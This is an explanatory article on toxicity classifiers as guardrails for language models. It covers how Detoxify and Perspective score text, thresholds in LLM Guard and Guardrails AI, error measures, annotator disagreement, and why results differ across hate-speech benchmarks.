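# Toxicity classifiers as guardrails for language models: benchmarks, thresholds, long outputs and bias

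## How a toxicity classifier turns text into a score and a decision

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to judge the text rude, abusive or hateful. News publishers were among the first large users. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, opened a free scoring service called Perspective API in 2017, and the New York Times and others built it into their comment systems. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Chatbot developers later applied the same kind of classifier to the text that language models write.

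A toxicity classifier can form part of a guardrail, a check on a language model's input or output that can block, flag or replace text. The guardrail compares the classifier's score with a threshold that the developer sets, and treats the text as toxic if the score reaches it. The result determines what the user sees, such as an apology in place of an answer.

### One reply, from text to score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a diary entry as a student, and the chatbot writes, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay." The developer checks replies with unbiased-toxic-roberta, a classifier from the content-moderation company Unitary. The classifier builds on RoBERTa, a neural network for processing text that Facebook AI released in 2019.

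First, a tokenizer splits the reply into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word becomes several.

The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. In every layer, each token's vector takes in information from all the others, before and after it, so the vector for "stupid" can reflect that the word describes an essay rather than a person. Small models that read a whole text at once like this and return scores are called encoder classifiers. RoBERTa's usual limit is 512 tokens per pass.

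After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector for a marker that the tokenizer placed at the start of the text. It runs this vector through one more small layer to produce the pooled vector, 768 numbers that represent the whole reply.

For each of its labels the model multiplies the pooled vector by a set of learned weights and adds up the products, plus a constant. This gives a raw number z, which can be any size. A function called the sigmoid squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

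score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns a z of 0 into a score of 0.5, a z of 3 into 0.95, and a z of −3 into 0.05. Each label has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and one text can score high as both an insult and a threat.

Spark NLP's *English RoBertaForSequenceClassification Cased model (from unitary)* (2023) lists sixteen labels for this classifier. Seven are for general toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit content. The other nine are for mentions of a group, such as women, Muslims or people with a mental illness. A high score on one of those nine does not indicate toxicity, so a guardrail has to leave them out of its decision. The evaluation tool in Amazon's *Toxicity*, which runs the same classifier, returns only the first seven.

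Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a toxicity score of 99.70% for the diary sentence. The score comes from the company's Detoxify family of classifiers, which includes unbiased-toxic-roberta. Without the word "stupid", the score drops to 0.05%. Inverting the sigmoid gives z values of about 5.8 and −7.6, so removing one word lowered the raw number by more than 13. At any threshold between 0.0005 and 0.997, the classifier would flag the original sentence and pass the edited one. The original sentence insults nobody, and Unitary uses it to illustrate a known weakness, which is that words associated with swearing or insults tend to raise the score whatever the writer's tone or intent. The classifier is still more than a list of bad words, since "Women are not as smart as men" scores 91.41% without containing one.

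### Where the weights come from

Detoxify is Unitary's open-source library of three classifiers. Laura Hanu built it on data from three competitions that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The 2018 competition used comments from Wikipedia and required separate labels such as threat and insult. The 2019 competition used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and added labels for the identity groups mentioned in each comment. The 2020 competition combined the two sets and required a multilingual model. The classifier in the diary example was trained on the 2019 data.

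Up to ten human annotators rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", according to Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. The scheme described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion. The label is the aggregate of these ratings. A high score is therefore a prediction about how such annotators would have rated the text, and whether their ratings capture toxicity is disputed.

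Training starts from RoBERTa's published weights, which already encode a good deal about English because Facebook AI trained the network to fill in hidden words. The new classifier then reads labelled comments and pays a penalty for each wrong score. If y is the label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and p is the score, the usual penalty is

loss = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

A toxic comment that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. After each small batch of comments, the training program shifts all the weights, including the encoder's, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over many batches, the pooled vector comes to contain whatever information helps predict the annotators' labels. If the word "stupid" reliably predicted those labels, the classifier's score will depend on it.

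For the 2019 model, Unitary added a loss for the identity labels so that the network would learn to distinguish mentioning a group from attacking it. It also gave more weight to the toxicity labels of comments that carried identity labels. Unitary reports less biased scores on harmless sentences that name a group.

None of the training texts came from a chatbot. Unitary warns that its classifiers are likely to behave unexpectedly on text unlike the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data, and recommends further training on the user's own material.

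### From score to action

LLM Guard, an open-source Python library from the security company Protect AI, sits between an application and its language model and runs a chain of small checks called scanners. Its toxicity scanners have used the unbiased-toxic-roberta classifier since November 2023, according to Protect AI's *Changelog*.

The output scanner receives the finished reply and flags it if the toxicity score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default in Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*. The developer can have it score the whole reply at once or sentence by sentence. Scoring by sentence prevents polite sentences from masking an abusive one, but it ignores the context around each sentence. The scanner returns the text, whether it passed, and a risk score specific to LLM Guard. Protect AI changed how it calculates risk scores in May 2025, so scores logged before and after that release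 may not be comparable.

The application, not the scanner, decides what the user sees. In the sample program in Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a failed prompt check raises an error that stops the request. Another application might show a stock apology, ask the model for a second attempt, or let the reply through and log it for a human reviewer. At the default threshold, the diary entry would fail the check if this copy of the classifier scores it as Unitary reports. It may not, because LLM Guard loads the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Unitary warns that its Hugging Face copies give different results from the Detoxify library.

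Guardrails AI, a rival library, runs the same classifier as LLM Guard with a different cut-off. Its validator, described in *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, checks text sentence by sentence with a default threshold of 0.25. A sentence that scores 0.4 would therefore fail in Guardrails AI but pass in LLM Guard. As of October 2026, LLM Guard is archived and unmaintained, as Cankurt notes, though the package still installs.

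### Three kinds of checker

An encoder classifier like Unitary's runs on the developer's own machines, takes plain text and returns one score per label. Newer guardrails still use this design. SecuPi's *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, for example, joins a DeBERTa encoder to a small two-layer scoring head and checks for both toxicity and attempts to trick a model.

With a hosted service, the developer sends text to another company over the internet and gets scores back. Perspective API takes a sentence or short text and returns a toxicity score, plus scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. The developer chooses the threshold. Jigsaw will shut Perspective API down on December 31, 2026 and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

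OpenAI's free moderation endpoint accepts text or images. It returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines these categories, which include harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. There is no category for toxicity itself, so a reply that is merely rude may fit none of them, while polite instructions for shoplifting fit one. OpenAI's *Moderation* advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

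Guard models are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. They take in a conversation, often with the policy written out, and generate a verdict in words. Meta's Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a code for the category of harm. Version 3 has fourteen categories, S1 to S14, according to documentation from SISL, a Stanford research laboratory. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial". To get a score, a developer can read the probability that the guard model gave to the word "unsafe". Guard models are also much larger than encoder classifiers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests eleven guard models with 500 million to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and three encoder classifiers with 110 to 270 million.

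These kinds overlap. "Hosted" describes who runs the model, and a hosted service may well use an encoder. Developers can also replace one kind with another inside the same tool. For example, Guardrails AI (2026) now offers a version of its toxicity check that prompts a general language model, with seven categories of toxicity, and needs no local classifier.

### Checking the prompt and checking the output

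All three kinds can check the user's prompt, the model's output or both. LLM Guard's prompt and output scanners use the same classifier and the same default threshold of 0.5 (Protect AI, *Toxicity Scanner*). A prompt check can stop a request before the language model spends any computing time on it, but it may block an angry customer who swears at a chatbot and deserves an answer, and it can miss a polite prompt that draws out a hateful reply. An output check covers the text that the user is about to read, whatever the prompt was.

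An output can be hard to judge without its prompt. "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about library opening hours but hateful after a question about whether members of an ethnic group are thieves. A classifier that receives only the reply gives it the same score in both cases, whereas a guard model can read the question and answer together. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it turns down.

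### Counting the errors

The threshold affects both how often the classifier flags harmless text and how often it misses toxic text. An invented example of 100 chatbot replies, 20 of which people judged toxic and 80 harmless, illustrates the standard measures. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier in this example returns only four different scores.

| Score | Toxic replies | Harmless replies |
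|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the guardrail flags the top two rows, 23 replies in all, of which 15 are toxic and 8 harmless.

- Recall is the share of toxic texts that the guardrail flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
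- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic: 15 of 23, or 65%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.70. It is high only when both are high, and it takes no account of the 72 harmless replies that the guardrail rightly left alone.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The 20 toxic and 80 harmless replies form 1,600 pairs. The toxic reply scores higher in 1,320 of them and ties in 206, so the AUC is (1,320 + 103) / 1,600, or 0.89.

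| Threshold | Toxic flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 20 | 90% | 25% | 47% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 8 | 75% | 10% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 83% | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 removes 18 of the 20 false alarms but lets eight more toxic replies through. The classifier is the same in every row. Its AUC measures how well it ranks texts, while the other four measures depend on both the classifier and the threshold.

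Detoxify's published results are all based on AUC. Unitary reports a mean AUC of 0.986 for its 2018 model, close to the competition's winning 0.989, and 0.936 for the 2019 model on a measure that combines several AUCs. Both models rank website comments well, but these results don't show how many harmless replies LLM Guard would flag at a threshold of 0.5.

Guard models that answer in words also have a cut-off, though it is less visible. Harsh and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on 79,331 prompts and had to decide whether to count the answer "controversial" as safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe gave a recall of 47% and a precision of 89%. Counting it as unsafe raised recall to 84%, lowered precision to 69% and raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.76. They preferred the second option because they considered a miss more harmful than a false alarm. But their figures imply that it also raised the false positive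 rate, the share of safe prompts flagged as unsafe, from about 7% to about 46%. The labels are open to question, since every safe prompt came from a collection that defined "safe" as a Perspective score below a cut-off, and the test included no chatbot replies. Still, a guardrail that blocked anything like 46% of harmless messages would be unusable in most products, and a developer who looked only at recall and F1 would have had little warning of the problem.

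## What counts as toxic

Recall, precision and AUC can be calculated only after someone has decided which texts are toxic. Jigsaw made that decision for Perspective API and, through its Kaggle competitions, for Detoxify. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, so labelling a comment involves both judging its manner and predicting how readers will react.

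Perspective learned a broader category of toxicity than its public definition describes, because the crowd workers who labelled its training data had different instructions. Rieder and Skop (2021) report in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that a comment also qualified if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues criticise this mismatch, noting that the public definition joins its two conditions with "and", while the annotation scheme joined them with "or". Under the annotation scheme, an insult that nobody would leave over counted as toxic, as did a civil comment that puts readers off, though neither meets the public definition.

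This criticism applies less to unbiased-toxic-roberta, because the question for raters of the Civil Comments data joined the two conditions with "and". Jigsaw's slides on the Data Council site reproduce the question.

### Profanity, hate speech and harmful advice

Profanity depends on the words used, whatever the writer meant by them. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists profanity and toxicity as separate attributes. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each attribute in only one sentence and never explains how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole.

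In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) treat hate speech as an act of discrimination against people because of a characteristic such as race, gender or religion. "You are an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for such a characteristic. Implicit hate is hate speech that works through stereotypes, irony or coded language, without slurs, swearing or open abuse. One of their examples, from the ToxiGen dataset, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race or using a rude word.

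Harmful content is a wider category that depends on consequences. Polite instructions for mixing two cleaning products into a poisonous gas are neither rude nor hateful, and they give the user who asked for them no reason to leave the conversation. A toxicity classifier that gives them a low score is working as designed, so a guardrail needs another check to stop them. Researchers have often confused these categories. Among 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found some that set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured it with the toxicity score and didn't mention the difference.

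### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to texts that are often hard to classify. It has two columns for toxicity because the answer can depend on whether a text must meet both of Jigsaw's conditions or only one.

| Case | Profanity | Toxic if both conditions are necessary | Toxic if either is enough | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | Yes | No | If the rater finds swearing rude | No |
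| Courteous bigotry | No | Depends on the reader | If the rater notices the insult | Yes, implicit |
| A quoted slur | Yes | No | If the word alone repels the rater | No |
| A reclaimed slur | Yes | No, among people who use it this way | If an outsider judges it | No |
| A reply that condemns hate | Usually not | If the bigot's departure counts | If the reply is blunt | No |
| A villain's line in a story the user asked for | Sometimes | No, for that user | If the rater judges the line alone | Only if the story serves to promote hatred |

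None of the six contains dangerous advice, so a policy against harmful content covers them only if it lists hate or abuse among the harms.

Friendly swearing is the easiest case to judge. One post in *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), complains of mosquito bites that "fucking hurt". It attacks nobody and is unlikely to make anyone leave a conversation. Polite bigotry is harder to judge, because a member of the group it demeans may leave at once while other readers notice nothing wrong.

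Jigsaw's definition doesn't specify whose departure from a discussion matters, so it could cover replies that condemn hate. Someone who calls a racist remark disgusting is being rude to its author and may well drive him away, though Jigsaw presumably didn't mean to count that as toxic.

Whether a quoted or reclaimed slur is toxic depends on who is speaking. A victim who reports what an attacker shouted repeats the slur without endorsing it, and members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a sign of belonging. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so it can use a slur in this second way only when it writes in a character's voice. *Lost in Moderation* audited commercial moderation services and found that they over-flag both reclaimed slurs and replies to hate.

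Jigsaw had in mind a setting where commenters address other participants, but a chatbot may also write fiction in which a villain tells another character, "You people are vermin." A guardrail given only that line cannot distinguish it from a chatbot insulting its user.

Perspective's raters also saw each comment without the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that labels and scores of this kind treat toxicity as a property of isolated text, when it depends on the speaker, the target and what came before. The Perspective API site describes a later dataset whose raters could see the previous comment. That would help them judge a reply that condemns hate, but would help less with a reclaimed slur, which depends on the speaker's identity. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation, which would include a guardrail that blocks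 replies by itself, because the models made too many errors. It suggested uses such as helping human moderators choose what to review.

### Do toxic comments make people leave?

The evidence is mixed on whether toxic comments make people leave a discussion, which is part of Jigsaw's definition. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms and counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.6. As threads went on, fewer different people took part, but the share of toxic comments stayed roughly level. Participation also fell in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads. The study was observational, so it can't show what a given reader would have done in a more polite thread.

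*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that found toxic posts hold people's attention. The researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify. Over six weeks, this removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies, and cut the group's time on Facebook by about 9%.

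In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, but a profane post more entertaining. People may therefore stay out of curiosity even when they dislike what they read. A single toxicity score combines hateful and profane text, which affect readers differently.

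Direct attacks look more damaging. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) studied 57 million comments on Wikipedia editors' personal discussion pages. In the 100 days after a toxic comment, editors of the English edition were active for an average of 1.2 fewer days than similar editors who had received a harmless comment. Newcomers who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were also less likely to continue. The researchers acknowledge that a wider quarrel could have caused both the comment and the departure.

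The findings are compatible if toxicity repels its targets more than it repels onlookers. Most readers of a social media thread are onlookers, while a comment on a Wikipedia editor's own page addresses that editor. A chatbot that insults its user is closer to the Wikipedia case.

### From ten votes to one label

For Perspective's main model, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale like the one for Civil Comments. Jigsaw first tested the workers on comments with known answers, then merged their ratings into one label, according to Rieder and Skop. In Civil Comments, a comment usually counts as toxic if its combined rating is at least 0.5, meaning that roughly half of the annotators called it toxic. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation* applies this rule to a version of the data with ten annotators per comment, and about 8% of the comments are toxic under it.

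Such a rule discards information about how many annotators disagreed. A comment that five of ten annotators found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten found toxic, and a comment that four found toxic gets the same label as one that none did.

It also discards information about who was in the minority. Suppose a joke about deafness offends every deaf annotator and one in eight hearing annotators. On a panel of two deaf and eight hearing people, three of the ten would vote that the joke is toxic, so it would be labeled harmless. On a panel of five deaf and five hearing people, at least five would vote that it is toxic, and it would be labeled toxic.

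Developers can keep the share of votes instead of rounding it. The loss function from the previous section also accepts a fraction as its label y, and for y = 0.3 the loss is lowest when the score p is 0.3. A classifier that learns from such labels estimates what share of annotators would object. Hartmann and colleagues similarly want the scores of any successor to Perspective to reflect how far people agree. But the share doesn't show whether the three objectors were careless or were the only deaf people on the panel.

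### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Sap and colleagues showed in 2021 how much the choice of annotators can matter. They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Those who considered hate speech harmful found the same posts more offensive (0.45). Race mattered less than belief, with Black participants rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59. People with traditional values were more offended by harmless swearing (0.25). Attitudes also affected ratings of African American English.

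Their second study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 people, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Only some of the earlier associations replicated. The researchers also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This is weak evidence even about the version of Perspective they tested, because the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056) and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot.

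*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, reports a survey in which 17,280 participants judged comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

### Modelling the disagreement

Researchers have since tried to predict individual annotators' judgements instead of averaging them. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts the methods into three families. The oldest assumes that each text has one true label, which it estimates together with each annotator's typical errors. The second gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared encoder, so the model returns one prediction per person. The third represents each annotator as a vector and combines it with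 the vector for the text, which works even with thousands of annotators who each rated only a few texts. One such system, Jury Learning, lets a developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would vote.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes rather than different points of view. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that reproduced every vote would also reproduce those mistakes.

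The new methods also work worst for the people they were meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured how often each annotator disagreed with others on the same texts. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement raised the mean squared error by 0.025 of the squared rating range, or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of texts an annotator had rated made no significant difference, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve the problem. Some of the effect could be noise, since a person who clicks at random also disagrees often and is impossible to predict.

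### Is there a correct label to test against?

Most tests compare a classifier's decision with one label per text and count each mismatch as an error. That makes sense if three premises hold:

1. A text is either toxic or not, whoever reads it.
2. Annotators who know the definition can tell, apart from random slips.
3. The slips cancel out when enough annotators vote.

A majority vote can cancel out annotators' individual mistakes. If eleven annotators are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But this calculation fails if the annotators share a bias, because extra votes from the same pool then only make the biased verdict more likely.

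Studies by Sap, Kumar and their colleagues show that readers differ systematically. If a person's beliefs help predict their ratings, the differences between raters are not just random errors. The objection also counts against the idea that toxicity is independent of the reader, because Jigsaw's definition refers to people's reactions, and the same text can repel one person and amuse another.

Not every label is arbitrary, though. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite evidence that annotators agree more at the extremes of a hate scale, and that people in eight countries all regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. Labels are harder to settle for the texts in between, which include most of the hard cases above.

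The best reply to the objection, also from Röttger and colleagues, is that a developer can simply set a policy without needing a universal truth about toxicity. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply one written standard. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, each of which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

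| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Raters given a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions. Jigsaw's instructions, which contain a one-sentence definition and eight examples, seem closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines, so disagreement among its raters is unsurprising.

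The reply works, but it makes a label correct only relative to a written policy. Such a policy can settle how to label the villain's line by allowing abuse between characters in requested fiction, and annotators can then be right or wrong about whether a text breaks the rule. Even with 94% agreement, annotators still fall back on their own judgement in some cases, and high agreement doesn't make the policy fair. Röttger and colleagues warn that policy writers may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of the process.

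A policy does not change the weights of a classifier trained on other people's ratings. Guard models can read the policy in their prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity, and that developers track versions of prompts no more carefully than versions of models. To measure how well either kind of checker enforces a policy, a developer needs test replies that annotators labelled under that policy, because a test set with Jigsaw's labels measures agreement with Jigsaw's raters.

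## Why the same classifier does well on one benchmark and badly on another

A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled texts for testing classifiers. *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, found that a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another. In 2024 they sent texts from four public datasets to five commercial services: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. Each service scores several categories, so they chose the ones closest to each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. They ran the test in March and April and again in June and July, and the results were consistent.

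Two of the datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, consist mainly of open abuse. Civil Comments supplied 50,000 fairly long comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain supplied 14,000 short posts from Twitter and Gab. The other two, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, concentrate on implicit hate. SBIC supplied 33,000 texts and ToxiGen supplied 7,800, many of them written by a language model. Each cell below gives the share of hateful texts the service missed, then the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

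| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | – / 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

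(The dash replaces a published miss rate that doesn't fit the accuracy figure beside it.)

Perspective looks far too lenient if tested only on ToxiGen, where it missed three quarters of the hateful texts and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. On HateXplain it looks too strict, because it flagged 42% of the harmless posts. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate on ToxiGen, since Perspective ranked those texts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. Its AUC on HateXplain was only 0.70, and changing the threshold would not improve that ranking.

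### Open and implicit hate

Perspective missed about 21% of the hateful texts in each of the two datasets of open abuse, but 55% and 75% in the two datasets of implicit hate. Amazon's service also did worst on the implicit sets. One would expect this of classifiers trained on data in which most of the texts labeled toxic contain insults or slurs, because a sentence that demeans a group in polite words has few of the cues they learned to detect.

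Hartmann and colleagues also found more false alarms on the openly abusive datasets, but this pattern is weaker than the one for misses. Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of harmless texts in HateXplain but only 3% in Civil Comments, although both datasets contain plenty of open abuse. Explicitness helps explain the misses, but some other difference between these two datasets must explain the gap in false alarms.

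### The source and length of the texts

Text length may be one reason, since longer comments give a classifier more evidence. The auditors suggest that the longer texts in Civil Comments helped every service. But OpenAI's AUC was 0.87 on both Civil Comments and HateXplain, so length can't explain all the differences. The selection of texts probably mattered too. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the auditors kept only texts on which all annotators had agreed, which removes the disputed cases that are hard for any classifier.

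Changing the source of the texts can lower a classifier's score more than changing their language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder classifier on OLID, a collection of English social media posts, and tested it without further training on MLMA, a collection of posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless texts, fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Within MLMA, it was only 0.065 lower on French than on English, and 0.177 lower on Arabic.

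Ren and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to annotation standards. OLID's labels emphasise direct profanity and insults, while MLMA's compilers searched for posts with identity terms and labelled much indirect discrimination as offensive. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the share of offensive posts also differs, from about a third of OLID to 88% of MLMA's English test posts. A classifier with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% on both datasets would score a macro-F1 of 0.83 on OLID and 0.66 on MLMA. The difference in the share of offensive posts could therefore, by itself, produce a fall nearly half as large as the one they measured.

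Further training on 500 labelled English posts from MLMA raised macro-F1 on MLMA to only 0.510 and lowered it on the original OLID test from 0.795 to an average of 0.435.

### Who or what supplied the labels

Researchers can derive different labels from the same annotations. Davidson, a widely used dataset, sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. To reduce these to two classes, *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counts a tweet as hate if most annotators called it hateful, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hateful. Tweets that qualify only by the second rule make up 69.8% of its hate examples. Under a simple majority rule, none of them would count as hate, and a classifier that let them through would be scored as correct on them.

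In other benchmarks, machines produce some or all of the labels. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, prompted language models to write texts that break a particular safety rule, then harmless texts on the same topic. Each text is labelled according to the instruction, even if the model followed it poorly. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a benchmark of 32,460 texts from nine older datasets. Several language models relabelled the texts under one list of categories, and people adjudicated.

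Such labels also need checking. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit that compared automated safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges did substantially worse on ambiguous texts and unfamiliar kinds of data. These checks often cover few texts. For *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, two language models relabelled 25 texts from each benchmark. On BeaverTails, a dataset about chatbot safety, one model disagreed with the benchmark's labels on one text (a kappa of 0.92) and the other on two (0.84).

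### The mix of toxic and harmless texts

When toxic texts are rare, a classifier can have high accuracy without catching any of them. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied online communities for video games, especially otome (romance) games. Of the 2,053 Reddit posts they labelled by hand, 4.5% were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the time. COLD, a classifier for Chinese text, had 95% accuracy and zero recall on these mostly English posts.

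OpenAI's moderation endpoint also reached 95% accuracy, but it caught only 6% of the toxic posts and had an F1 of 0.09. Perspective caught 39% of them, but only a quarter of the posts it flagged were toxic. Its F1 was 0.30, even with the threshold that Zhang and colleagues chose to maximize its F1 on these same posts. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model, reached an F1 of 0.78 with a prompt that included five examples. Part of its advantage may come from the labelling rules, which count strong language about a game or its story as toxic only if it includes a direct insult, slur, threat or harassment. A prompt can convey some of these rules to GPT-4o mini, whereas Perspective takes no instructions.

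Most benchmarks have a far more even mix of toxic and non-toxic text than a real forum, which raises precision. At the recall and false positive rate Perspective had on Civil Comments in the five-service audit, 96% of the comments it flagged would be hateful if half of all comments were, but only 68% would be if 8% of all comments were. Recall and the false positive rate don't shift with the mix in this way, because each is calculated within one class of texts. The audit's table is therefore fairly robust to an inconsistency in the paper, which describes all four datasets as evenly balanced although its HateXplain figures imply that about 59% of those posts were hateful.

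### Overlap with the training data

In the audit, Perspective did best on Civil Comments, with an AUC of 0.97, and Jigsaw helped develop both the classifier and the dataset. In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a classifier has learned the scheme, but not necessarily that it detects toxicity. Amazon's classifier also had an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments. The dataset is public, so Amazon could have trained on it, but outsiders can't check. Unitary did train unbiased-toxic-roberta on Civil Comments.

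A classifier trained on part of a benchmark has an advantage even when it is tested on texts held back from training. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, merged earlier datasets into a benchmark called GuardEval and trained a guard model, GGuard, on part of it. In their test on prompts, GGuard had a macro-F1 of 0.83, against 0.64 for OpenAI's service and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Unlike the other two, GGuard had been trained on texts from the same sources, with the same kind of labels, so the gap reflects familiarity with the data as well as skill.

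A stricter test uses only datasets that played no part in training. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports such a test for encoder classifiers trained only on synthetic hate speech. The best classifier reached an F1 above 0.70 on three of four outside datasets, even though those datasets define and grade hate differently. Classifiers often transfer poorly to new datasets, but training data can be designed to improve transfer.

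### Mismatched categories

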